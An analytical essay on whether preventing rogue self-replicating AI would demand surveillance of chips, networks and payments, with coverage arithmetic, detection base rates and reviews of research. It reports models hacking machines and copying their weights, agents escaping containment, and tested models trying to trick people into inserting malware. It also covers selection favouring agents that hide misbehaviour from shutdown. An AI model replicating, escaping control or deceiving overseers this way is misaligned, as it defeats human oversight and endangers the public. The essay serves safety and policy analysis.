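# Preventing rogue AI replication and the pressure toward universal surveillance

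## What the argument claims and where it comes from

A rogue replicator is an AI system that makes working copies of itself and that no person or organisation controls. Some people who worry about such systems propose using trustworthy AI systems, called AI enforcers, to find and stop them. According to one argument, an enforcer would have to do much more than a very good antivirus program does. Rogue replicators would be rare and would multiply quickly, so an enforcer that had to stop them reliably would need to watch chips, networks and payments everywhere, before anything had gone wrong. A large part of human activity now runs through all three.

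In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported experiments suggesting that small AI models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap, internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes (Zhou and Freeman 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). The program would break into a device, copy over its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) or download them again from a public site, run on the device's own processor, and search for the next device. Ordinary worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, already spread in much this way, but a worm containing a model could also work out how to use a device that nobody had prepared it for. Zhou and Freeman expect that it might spread slowly, with the number of copies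 doubling over days, and be hard to shut down because there is no central machine to switch off.

Suppose a government gives an AI enforcer the job of clearing the worm from the boxes, whose owners don't know that anything is wrong. The enforcer can ask internet providers for traffic records or ask manufacturers for access to the devices, but either request would also affect millions of homes with no infected box. If the enforcer misses one box and copies double every three days, about a thousand boxes will be infected within a month. It would do better to monitor every box before the worm reaches any of them. The prevention logic is that if a late response fails, the enforcer must detect and act before any outbreak.

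### How things stand

As of early December 2026, nobody had reported an AI copy that escaped and stayed free, renting or hijacking one machine after another. Laboratories had shown that AI systems can copy themselves, at least in simplified tests, and AI agents had escaped from places where their operators meant to keep them.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes events that people lump together under phrases like "rogue AI". An AI agent can break into somebody else's computer, or break out of the environment its operators built to confine it. Both had happened when he wrote in October, and his running example is the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Full escape, which would include a lasting rogue replicator, was still hypothetical, as was infiltration by an AI insider, though he thought both might be near.

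The year's other incidents varied. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes that case to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that is harder to attribute to a configuration mistake. Models under test had tried to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project. That is alarming, but it is not replication. At the end of November, Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines for school technology offices in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*. His list comprises a containment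 failure, a misconfigured test, a problem of misplaced trust between a coding tool and its host machine, and a controlled study, but no self-sustaining population of copies.

### Selection among copies

The deeper worry about rogue replication is what a population of copies turns into, even if a single stray copy would be harmless. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all three because developers build many different agents for different jobs, new versions descend from old ones by copying, imitation or modification, and some versions will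 spread much further than others.

A small difference in replication rate is enough for one variant to dominate the population. If two variants start with one copy each, and one doubles every three days while the other doubles every four, then after sixty days the faster one has doubled twenty times and the slower one fifteen, so the faster outnumbers the slower by 32 to 1. If the faster variant replicates faster because it ignores requests to shut down, most of the population now ignores them too, even if nobody intended this.

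Hendrycks calls the traits that win such contests selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that they spread an agent's own information at the expense of others, with or without a motive. He imagines an agent with the rule "never break the law" competing against one whose rule is, in effect, "don't get caught". The second agent has more options, so it gains an advantage whenever breaking the law is useful. He doubts that testing can eliminate such agents. In a large population, people are less likely to turn off the few agents that hide their bad behaviour, so hiding becomes more common over time. An enforcer who removes the conspicuous replicators therefore leaves the better-hidden ones free to multiply.

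How much of this applies to rogue replicators is uncertain. Hendrycks wrote mainly about AI systems that companies and armies choose to deploy under pressure from rivals, and much of his support consists of analogies to web browsers, lions and cuckoos. He treats it as settled that selection will operate but leaves open how strongly, which depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how much they vary and how fierce the competition is. Outside human control, selection might depend more directly on the ability to survive and spread, because customers and regulators would not be choosing between systems. But rogue replicators might also vary less. Copies of the same weights file are identical, and a worm that downloads its weights from a public site for each new copy discards any changes made to them. Selection could then act only on the surrounding code and instructions, unless the replicators retrained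 themselves or several different models escaped. There is therefore good reason to expect a large, varied, long-lived population to become harder to deal with, but much less reason to expect this of an outbreak in its first weeks.

One remedy Hendrycks considers is an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the collective that holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Cooperating AI systems, with human help, would band together against any AI system that tried to seize too much power. Hendrycks takes this mechanism from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups keep would-be tyrants down in the same way. Hendrycks reasons that incentives and regulations could help prevent a malicious AI from emerging, but that laws matter little when there is no one to enforce them. He thinks a Leviathan is the best protection against a malicious AI that already exists.

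Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan fails if one agent is more powerful than the rest combined, and that power tends to concentrate. The Leviathan's members might also collude against humans, which would be catastrophic, so it cannot be fully independent of people, yet people have little to offer advanced AI systems in return. His Leviathan is a coalition of AI systems with differing goals that hold one another in check, rather than an enforcer with a government mandate. He discusses who would hold power in it but does not work out how much of the world it would have to monitor.

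The case for the enforcer can also start from hardware. If chips keep improving and models keep getting more efficient, a dangerous model will eventually run on machines too common for anyone to monitor. Guarding the big data centres will then no longer be enough, and larger, trusted AI systems inside them seem like the natural candidates to track down the small ones outside.

### The argument in six steps

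The surveillance argument takes the enforcer as given and asks what the job would involve.

1. Outbreaks of rogue replicators grow fast, so a response that begins after the outbreak does is likely to come too late.
2. One surviving copy can restart an outbreak.
3. Rogue replicators are rare, and from the outside they look like ordinary activity.
4. They need compute (the chips and machine time on which AI systems are trained and run), network connections and money.
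5. Reliable prevention therefore requires advance sight of compute, networks and payments.
6. An AI enforcer charged with prevention will seek that sight, and the power to act on it.

Growth depends on the reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it stops or is stopped. The population grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. Azhar (2026) recounts in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* that a graduate student's worm infected some 6,000 computers within a day in 1988, a tenth of the internet at the time. A model's weights are far larger than that worm's code and take longer to copy. A replicator that doubles over days would leave defenders more time to respond than the universities had in 1988.

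The second step concerns refuges, which are sets of machines that the enforcer cannot see and where copies can persist and multiply. A refuge makes eradication impossible, but an enforcer that kept the number of copies low indefinitely might still prevent nearly all the harm. The third step concerns rarity, measured by the base rate, which is the share of examined machines that are infected. When the base rate is very low, a search covers an enormous number of uninfected machines for each infected one.

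The design of RepliBench, a suite of tests for autonomous replication, supports the claim about what replicators need. Black, Stickland and colleagues built it around four abilities: obtaining resources, exfiltrating a model's weights (copying them from where their owner keeps them), replicating onto new compute, and persisting there for long periods. These match the fourth step fairly well. The match is weakest for money, because a replicator has to pay to rent cloud servers but not to run on hijacked TV boxes. If its weights are on a public site, it doesn't need to exfiltrate them either.

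The fifth step greatly broadens the enforcer's job, and it is weaker than it looks. If a replicator cannot do without compute, then complete control of compute would be enough, and nobody would have to monitor bank transfers. The case for monitoring all three assumes that each kind of monitoring would miss too much on its own. The step also depends heavily on what "reliable" means. Coverage is the share of machines on which the enforcer would catch a copy before it reproduces. Outbreaks will die out if coverage is high enough to push the reproduction number below one. Preventing any outbreak from starting requires close to total coverage, and the enforcer must also monitor precursors, which are lawful acts or purchases, such as renting chips or studying training methods, that could come before an outbreak but almost never do.

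The last step is a prediction about how an AI system would behave, and it does not follow from the other five. It relies on the idea of an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps reach another. More data and more authority would help with nearly any version of the enforcer's task. But instead of seeking them, an enforcer might report that it cannot meet its target with the powers it has and leave the decision to the people it works for.

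Someone who accepts all six steps may conclude that wide monitoring is necessary, that an enforcer will seek it, and that it will become control over people. The steps do not mention control over people, and one of these beliefs can be true without the others. Monitoring might be necessary while an obedient enforcer never asks for it, in which case some outbreaks succeed. An enforcer might press for far more data than its job requires. Meters on chips might record how much computing is done but reveal almost nothing about who is doing it.

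The argument's three claims also need different kinds of evidence. Whether monitoring is necessary depends on growth rates, detection rates and the quality of the alternatives, and much of this can be calculated. Experiments on how AI systems plan, and on how training and permissions affect their plans, can help show whether an enforcer would seek monitoring. The best evidence on whether monitoring would lead to control is the record of human institutions. The dangers there are known as function creep, in which a power or data system spreads to purposes beyond its original one, and lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes very hard for anyone to reverse.

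### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The closest precursor to this argument is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper about technology in general by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has by then sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

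That condition is roughly the present one, and he says it has three features. States cannot watch and intercept well enough to stop virtually every attempt by an individual or small group to do something illegal that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are involved. And motives vary widely enough that a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly.

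Bostrom's leading thought experiment is a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and confiscating the materials would fail because civilisation can hardly do without metal and scraps of glass lie everywhere. That leaves informants, raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to cope with inventions that put mass destruction within anyone's reach would require ubiquitous real-time surveillance of the whole world. In some scenarios, he adds, the system would have to be in place before the invention.

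If a rogue replicator takes the place of the apocalyptic residual, most of the six steps follow. The same thought experiment also shows where they could fail. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce, and when Bostrom wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons. Keeping the number that low did not require surveillance inside people's homes. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the compute that a dangerous replicator needs is scarce, like plutonium, or widely available, like glass.

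The stakes may differ as well. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade, because he is concerned with harms serious enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. A worm that slows down people's televisions does far less damage than that. The six steps contain no premise about how much damage a replicator would do, so they can show at most that stopping every outbreak would require wide surveillance. They leave open whether stopping every outbreak would justify that surveillance.

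Bostrom writes that his paper's implications "by no means settle" whether more surveillance or stronger global governance would be desirable, because the paper does not cover other weighty considerations. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also points to narrower measures that would give partial protection, such as leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, covers a conference appearance in which he described cameras that everyone would wear around their necks, with AI systems screening the footage and alerting human officers. He told the newspaper that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and he granted that such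 a system would have "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

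## Why fast growth favours acting before an outbreak

If a population of copies doubles every T hours and the enforcer responds after D hours, the enforcer faces 2^(D/T) copies for each one that escaped. A delay of one doubling time leaves two copies to find, ten doubling times leave about a thousand, and twenty leave about a million. Whether a late response fails therefore depends on how long the enforcer takes relative to the doubling time.

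### How fast copies could multiply

The fastest measured copying time for an AI system that breaks into its targets is about 54 minutes per copy, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, on the first machine and gave it a single prompt. It broke into the second machine, copied over its weights and the software that runs them, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth, all without human intervention. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

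Each model in that chain made one copy. If every copy instead kept making another every 54 minutes, there would be about 100 copies after 6 hours and about 10,000 after 12. Air and colleagues compare the models' copying times of 30 to 60 minutes with the ten days that a typical company takes to detect an intruder, a figure they attribute to the security firm Mandiant. At the 54-minute pace, ten days allows 268 doublings, which would give more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe, though the replicator would run out of machines long before then.

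Even the 12-hour figure is a best case for the replicator. The researchers wrote the target web applications themselves, giving each one an easy flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have. Each application also stored login details for its machine, which real applications rarely do, and the prompt named the target. A replicator at large would have to find machines that it could reach and break into, and that had a graphics processor with enough memory to run the model. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck. Only a small share of the servers on the public internet have suitable processors.

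Most attempts also failed. In separate controlled runs on simulated machines, a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, produced a working copy in 19 per cent of attempts at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Those figures exclude runs in which the model refused to take part, as it did in 327 of 421 runs at the third step.

The timed chain used a different model and set-up, so combining its 54 minutes with these success rates gives only a rough sense of scale. If every copy tries once every 54 minutes and 9 per cent of attempts work, the population doubles in about 7 hours, and one copy becomes about three after 12 hours instead of 10,000. At 6 per cent, it doubles in just under 11 hours. A low success rate therefore gives defenders hours or days, but it does not make a ten-day delay safe. Even at 6 per cent, that delay would allow about six million copies, provided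 that suitable machines never ran out and failed attempts never exposed the replicator.

Success rates were also climbing. Air and colleagues tested successive Claude models on the first step. The models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent.

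A second experiment found much slower spread. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm driven by a freely downloadable model into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (servers, workstations and small connected devices). Over 15 seven-day runs, the worm installed working copies of itself on an average of 20.4 machines per run, or 62 per cent of the network, and the longest chains ran to seven generations. It succeeded in 44 per cent of its attempts to take over a machine. On three additional machines, whose flaws had become public only after the model's training ended, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded.

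The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Its growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed as the easy targets ran out. It added three or four machines a day rather than doubling at regular intervals. Guan and colleagues attribute the pace to the hundreds of model calls each target required. They point out that defenders would have more time to respond than with a worm that replays a fixed attack, but expect that advantage to shrink as models get faster.

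In other respects the conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one flaw, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and any machine could reach any other. The copies also shared a pool of processors, and a worm that had to find all its own processors might have spread more slowly. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. A network of 33 machines is also too small to show how an outbreak of thousands would grow, because even if the number of infected machines doubled at every step, the worm would fill the network in about five steps.

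These experiments leave open a wide range of possible growth speeds. Zhou and Freeman's household worm would be near the slow end. If it doubled every three days, a ten-day delay would leave about ten copies for each one that escaped, and people could deal with them by hand if anyone noticed. If copies doubled every hour, people would be far too slow to contain them by hand.

### How much coverage stops growth

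An enforcer doesn't have to catch every copy to end an outbreak. Let b be the number of new copies that each copy would make if there were no enforcer, before a fault, a repair or an annoyed owner put an end to it. Let c be the coverage. If copies land on machines at random, the enforcer catches a share c of them before they reproduce, and each copy leaves b(1 − c) successors that go on to reproduce. This is the reproduction number with the enforcer at work, and it is below one when

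c > 1 − 1/b.

If each copy would make 2 more, growth stops once coverage exceeds 50 per cent. The threshold is 90 per cent for 10 new copies and 99 per cent for 100. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people a vaccination campaign must reach. Outbreaks die out even though some people remain unprotected, because an infected person meets too few of them.

Speed matters even though the formula doesn't include doubling time, because a faster copy makes more copies before anyone finds it, which raises b. Suppose a copy survives for the ten days in Mandiant's figure and tries to reproduce every 54 minutes, which allows 268 attempts. If every attempt succeeded, b would be 268 and the enforcer would need 99.6 per cent coverage. With a success rate of 9 per cent, b would be about 24 and the required coverage about 96 per cent. If the machines' owners also found intruders within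 one day, b would fall to 2.4 and the required coverage to less than 60 per cent. Anything else that lowers b, such as patching flaws or dividing networks into sealed-off segments, also reduces the coverage the enforcer needs.

### The refuge problem

All of this assumes that copies land at random. If 99 per cent of a million machines are covered, and each copy of a replicator would make 10 more if nothing stopped it, random landing gives a reproduction number of 0.1, and outbreaks die out almost at once. But the 10,000 uncovered machines might all be in a country that refuses inspection, or all be one brand of device that the enforcer cannot read. If a copy there places half its new copies on other machines in the same group, it makes five that the enforcer cannot see, and each of those makes five more. The outbreak grows until it fills the group, while average coverage remains 99 per cent.

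More generally, if copies in a refuge place a share q of their offspring inside it, the outbreak grows there whenever b × q is above one, regardless of coverage in the rest of the world.

A replicator could end up in a refuge without being clever. Copies that land on covered machines disappear and the others carry on, so after a few generations most of the survivors are in places that the enforcer cannot see. If they tend to attack nearby machines, their offspring will land there too. *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study of defences against worms (Moore, Shannon and colleagues), mentions Code Red II, an ordinary worm that more often targeted machines whose internet addresses were close to its own.

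Dividing the job among several enforcers creates a similar difficulty. Suppose two networks each have their own enforcer, and every copy makes 0.6 new copies in its own network and 0.5 in the other. An enforcer that counted only the copies made within its own network would conclude that its outbreak was dying out, but both populations would grow because every copy makes 1.1 in total. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar example for compromised AI agents, using assumed rather than measured inputs. The reproduction number within each of its two groups is below one, but traffic between the groups raises the overall figure to 1.092.

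The refuge problem is the strongest reason in the argument for universal monitoring. The coverage formula allows exceptions, since at b = 10 almost a tenth of the world's machines could go unwatched. But if copies can collect on the unwatched machines, any exempt country, private network or type of device is a possible refuge, and the case for monitoring it remains even if coverage elsewhere is excellent.

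But a refuge is dangerous only in proportion to the number of suitable machines in it. If it has fifty machines that can each run one copy, it can never hold more than fifty copies. An enforcer can also monitor a refuge's connections to the outside without seeing inside it. In Matsuoka's example, isolating agents from outside contact and limiting how long a compromise could persist lowered the reproduction number from 1.092 to 0.381. Refuges are therefore a strong reason to monitor or isolate every large group of capable machines, but a much weaker reason to monitor every machine.

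### No escapes, or few copies

The coverage an enforcer needs also depends on its goal. Suppose a government wants a 99 per cent chance that no replicator gets away, and it expects 1,000 attempts over some period. If it misses each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, then (1 − p)^1000 must be at least 0.99. So p can be at most about 0.00001, or one miss in 100,000 attempts. If there were 10,000 attempts, the limit would be about one in a million.

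Now suppose the government asks only that the population stay small. In each generation, a new replicators escape and each existing copy leaves m successors on average, where m is the reproduction number with the enforcer at work. If m is below one, the population settles at a level N where the new arrivals make up for the losses, so N = a + mN, and therefore

N = a/(1 − m).

With five escapes per generation and m at 0.8, the expected population levels off at 25. It would level off at 10 if m were 0.5, and at 100 if m were 0.95.

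The table compares the coverage required under each standard, still assuming that copies land at random.

| Copies each copy would make with no enforcer | Coverage at which growth stops | Coverage that holds m at 0.8 | Coverage for a 99 per cent chance of no escape in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 99.999% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 99.999% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.2% | 99.999% |

If each copy makes 10 more, an enforcer can miss 8 per cent of copies and still contain the population. To prevent every escape, it can miss only 0.001 per cent, 8,000 times less. Most of the demand for total coverage therefore comes from choosing the no-escape standard, and much less comes from growth.

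The choice depends on how much damage one copy could do. Twenty-five copies that steal processing time are a nuisance comparable to ordinary computer crime. If each copy could help somebody make a pandemic virus, few people would accept even one at large, and the danger from that one would be just as serious if it never reproduced. Defending the no-escape standard therefore requires evidence about what individual replicators can do, as well as how fast they multiply.

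Containment also has weaknesses. The population of 25 is an average, so it will sometimes be larger, and m will not stay constant. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software could push m above one overnight. If m rose from 0.8 to 1.2, a population of 25 with five new escapes per generation would reach about 1,900 after twenty generations, or 18 hours at Palisade's pace. An enforcer relying on containment would need to keep m well below one and notice quickly when it rose.

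Refuges make containment harder too, but they don't rule it out. Copies escape steadily from a full refuge. If 250 leave in each generation and the enforcer holds m to 0.2 everywhere else, about 310 copies will be at large outside at any time. Whether that is tolerable again depends on what each copy can do. Containment outside the refuge would also limit the selection that worries Hendrycks. When m is 0.8, an escaped copy and its descendants total five on average before the line dies out, which leaves little time for better-hidden variants to take over, though lines inside the refuge could last much longer.

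### What it took to stop computer worms

Past outbreaks of ordinary worms offer a check on this arithmetic, although those worms were far smaller than an AI model and could not adapt. The extreme case is Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The San Diego Supercomputer Center put the number infected at more than 75,000. The copying time in Palisade's chain was about 380 times as long as Slammer's doubling time. At Slammer's initial rate, one infected machine would have become almost 18,000 by the time a defender reacted, if reacting took two minutes. Paxson, Savage and colleagues later concluded that the worm had spread too fast for any human response.

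*Internet Quarantine* examines how fast and how widespread an automatic response would have to be. Moore and colleagues modelled their simulations on Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001. They began with an ideal case in which every machine took part in the defence and learned of each infection at the same moment. They counted the defence as completely effective if, in 95 out of 100 simulated outbreaks, it kept infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after a day.

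A defence that blocked the addresses of machines known to be infected had to react within 20 minutes to stop Code Red. This limit can be derived from how the worm spread. It tried internet addresses at random, about ten a second, and roughly one in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine took about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. If infected machines were blocked sooner than that, each infected fewer than one other on average and the outbreak died out. This is the same condition as the coverage formula, expressed in time instead of machines.

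Defenders had longer, about two hours, if they could filter traffic for a pattern common to every copy of the worm, because a single detection then protected everyone. Faster worms shortened both time limits. Against a worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second, even pattern filtering had to start within two minutes.

An AI enforcer might not be able to rely on one pattern to filter out every copy. In Palisade's experiments, the copies moved their weights by several different methods and set themselves up differently on each machine. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm looks different, filtering is no better than blocking addresses one at a time. The enforcer would then have to stop each copy before it reproduced, which means within 30 to 60 minutes at the speeds Air and colleagues measured. That is somewhat longer than Code Red allowed, but far shorter than ten days.

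Moore and colleagues then stopped assuming that everyone took part, and used a map of the internet's networks from the day of the Code Red outbreak. With a two-hour reaction time, the worm still infected more than 25 per cent of vulnerable machines when three-quarters of customer networks had pattern filters at their edges. It infected less than 5 per cent when the filters were at the 40 best-connected internet providers.

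Filtering by the 100 best-connected providers did not contain a worm ten times as fast. The filters covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, but the worm could still spread through the remaining 0.3 per cent, and it reached 18 per cent of vulnerable machines however quickly the providers reacted. That 18 per cent figure does not apply to the AI replicators tested so far, which copy themselves far more slowly. But the result shows that a defence with very high average coverage can still fail against a fast enough replicator.

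These results only partly support the surveillance argument. Nearly complete defences did fail against fast worms, but the location of the filters mattered more than their number. Filters at a hundred large providers worked much better than filters at half of all customer networks, which numbered more than 5,000. An enforcer with access to a few central points might therefore achieve more than one whose efforts are spread across millions of homes.

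Moore and colleagues were pessimistic about the prospects. They cite Kephart and White, who showed in 1991 that limited defences can hold back a computer virus as long as its infection rate stays below a critical threshold. But the viruses of that period needed people to pass them on. Worms spread without human help and can do so many orders of magnitude faster, but people still repair machines at about the same speed as before. After Code Red, people took sixteen days to fix the flaw the worm had exploited on most of the affected machines, and thousands still had it six weeks after the outbreak.

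The filters in these simulations had to be in place before an outbreak, along with the authority to block traffic without asking anyone, but they blocked nothing until the worm had begun to spread. The owners of such a defence need not investigate people who might one day release a worm. The prevention logic goes further when it requires the enforcer to act on lawful precursors. The record of computer worms gives good reason to build fast defences early, but much less reason to intervene before an outbreak.

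### What a late response would involve

The case for early action also depends on how bad the alternatives are. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a November 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer examines three ways the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to a rogue AI that had spread or was about to spread around the world and threatened human life on a large scale. He finds serious problems with each.

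The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Strong pulses reach only a fairly small area beneath each explosion. Vermeer estimates it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States, and around 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The buildings of large data centres might shield much of the equipment inside, while the power grid that people depend on could be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

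Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard to do. One method is to make the largest network providers withdraw the routing announcements that tell traffic where to go, but most of those providers are probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this method might be more feasible. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain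 the replicators, and people would still have to organise their removal without the internet.

The remaining option is specialised AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing resources a rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI, essentially an enforcer sent in after the outbreak, that would track the rogue AI from system to system and delete it. The hunter/killer would need enough independence to beat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. It might have far more computing power, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

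Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is imperative if no effective remedy exists, but not that prevention requires universal monitoring. He mentions preventive measures including research on making AI systems safe, AI guardrails for other AI systems, and a halt to development, without ranking them. His paper is strong evidence against waiting until replicators are everywhere. But he deliberately leaves out local responses such as cutting power to a data centre, so the paper offers little evidence about a response that begins when there are a hundred copies in three data centres. He suggests that countries that planned together beforehand could act quickly at local and national level instead of resorting to one global measure.

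*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from another RAND project, describes four runs of a two-hour exercise on responding late to an outbreak. People with experience of government played senior national security officials advising the US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the officials learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

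Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. The scenario largely determined this conclusion, because it began with a massive attack by an unknown culprit and gave the agents another week to spread. The exercise is therefore poor evidence of how likely such an outbreak is or how fast it would grow. It is more useful for understanding why officials might lose time even after noticing something wrong.

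Much of the difficulty was working out who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, participants wanted to deter it from acting elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. They also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but did not know which those were or whether the government could switch them off without stopping everything else. If the replicators double every hour and have enough machines, their population grows about 17-million-fold during a day of such discussion.

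Participants asked for many things they would have needed before the attack: a response plan, backups for essential services, secure ways to communicate, and a quick way to analyse unfamiliar AI systems. None of these requires the government to watch everyone's computers. But Smith and colleagues report that the government could do little to monitor the agents' behaviour by itself, and would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks for information.

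## Why finding rare rogue systems means watching everyone

Early in an outbreak, an enforcer would be searching for a handful of rogue replicators among millions of ordinary programs. Suppose it monitors 10 million workloads (jobs that people run on their own or rented computers) and 10 are rogue. Inspecting 1 per cent at random would give it less than a 10 per cent chance of inspecting even one rogue workload. An enforcer that starts without suspects therefore has to examine nearly everything, and almost everything it examines will belong to innocent people.

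### Ten real alarms and 10,000 false ones

An enforcer looking for 10 rogue workloads among 10 million might have a very good detector, which raises an alarm for 99 per cent of rogue workloads and only 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. On average, it would catch 9.9 of the 10 rogue workloads but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If a person spent an hour checking each alarm, one round of monitoring would take 1,250 people a full eight-hour day.

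Let r be the base rate, d the share of rogue workloads that set off the alarm, and f the share of innocent workloads that do. The share of alarms that are real is then

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

In this example, 10 of 10 million workloads are rogue, or one in a million, and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones. Catching more of the rogue workloads barely raises the share of alarms that are real, since a detector that caught all 10 would still raise 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the share of workloads that are rogue.

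Security researchers met this problem before AI agents existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that on reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate limits how well a system can detect computer break-ins. Beznosov's university lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), reproduce the worked example, in which a network logs a million records a day and two break-ins account for 20 of them. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are real. Axelsson expected frequent false alarms to teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

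That example concerns ordinary break-ins, but the same arithmetic applies to anything rare. The 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate used here is an assumption, and an AI enforcer could achieve a different one.

The enforcer would also have to keep searching, since a new replicator could appear at any time. If it checked every workload once a day and false alarms were random, an innocent workload that ran all year would have a 31 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably be flagged repeatedly, which would spare most people but be much worse for the rest.

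### Why false alarms push towards joining data

Suppose the detector works from records of chip use, and the enforcer adds an equally accurate detector that works from records of network traffic and makes errors independently of the first. If the enforcer acts only when both raise an alarm, it catches 99 per cent of 99 per cent of the rogue workloads, or about 98 per cent. The traffic detector clears all but 0.1 per cent of the 10,000 innocent workloads that the chip detector flags, which leaves about 10 false alarms. Half of the alarms are now real. To do as well with chip records alone, the enforcer would need a detector that raised a thousandth as many false alarms.

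The enforcer could ask for traffic records only for the roughly 10,010 workloads that the chip detector flagged, about 0.1 per cent of the total. But if the revealing traffic has already passed, somebody must have kept records of it for all 10 million workloads before any of them was under suspicion. The network records must also share identifiers with the chip records, so that traffic can be matched to workloads. Checking in stages therefore greatly reduces how much the enforcer reads, but has much less effect on how much companies have to store.

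Requiring both alarms also doubles the misses, from 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100, while the no-escape standard allows only about 1 in 100,000. The table compares several rules for detectors of the same quality with independent errors.

| The enforcer acts when an alarm comes from | Rogue workloads missed | False alarms among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| The only detector | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Both of two detectors | 2 in 100 | 10 |
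| Either of two detectors | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Any of three detectors | 1 in a million | 30,000 |
| At least two of four detectors | 4 in a million | 60 |

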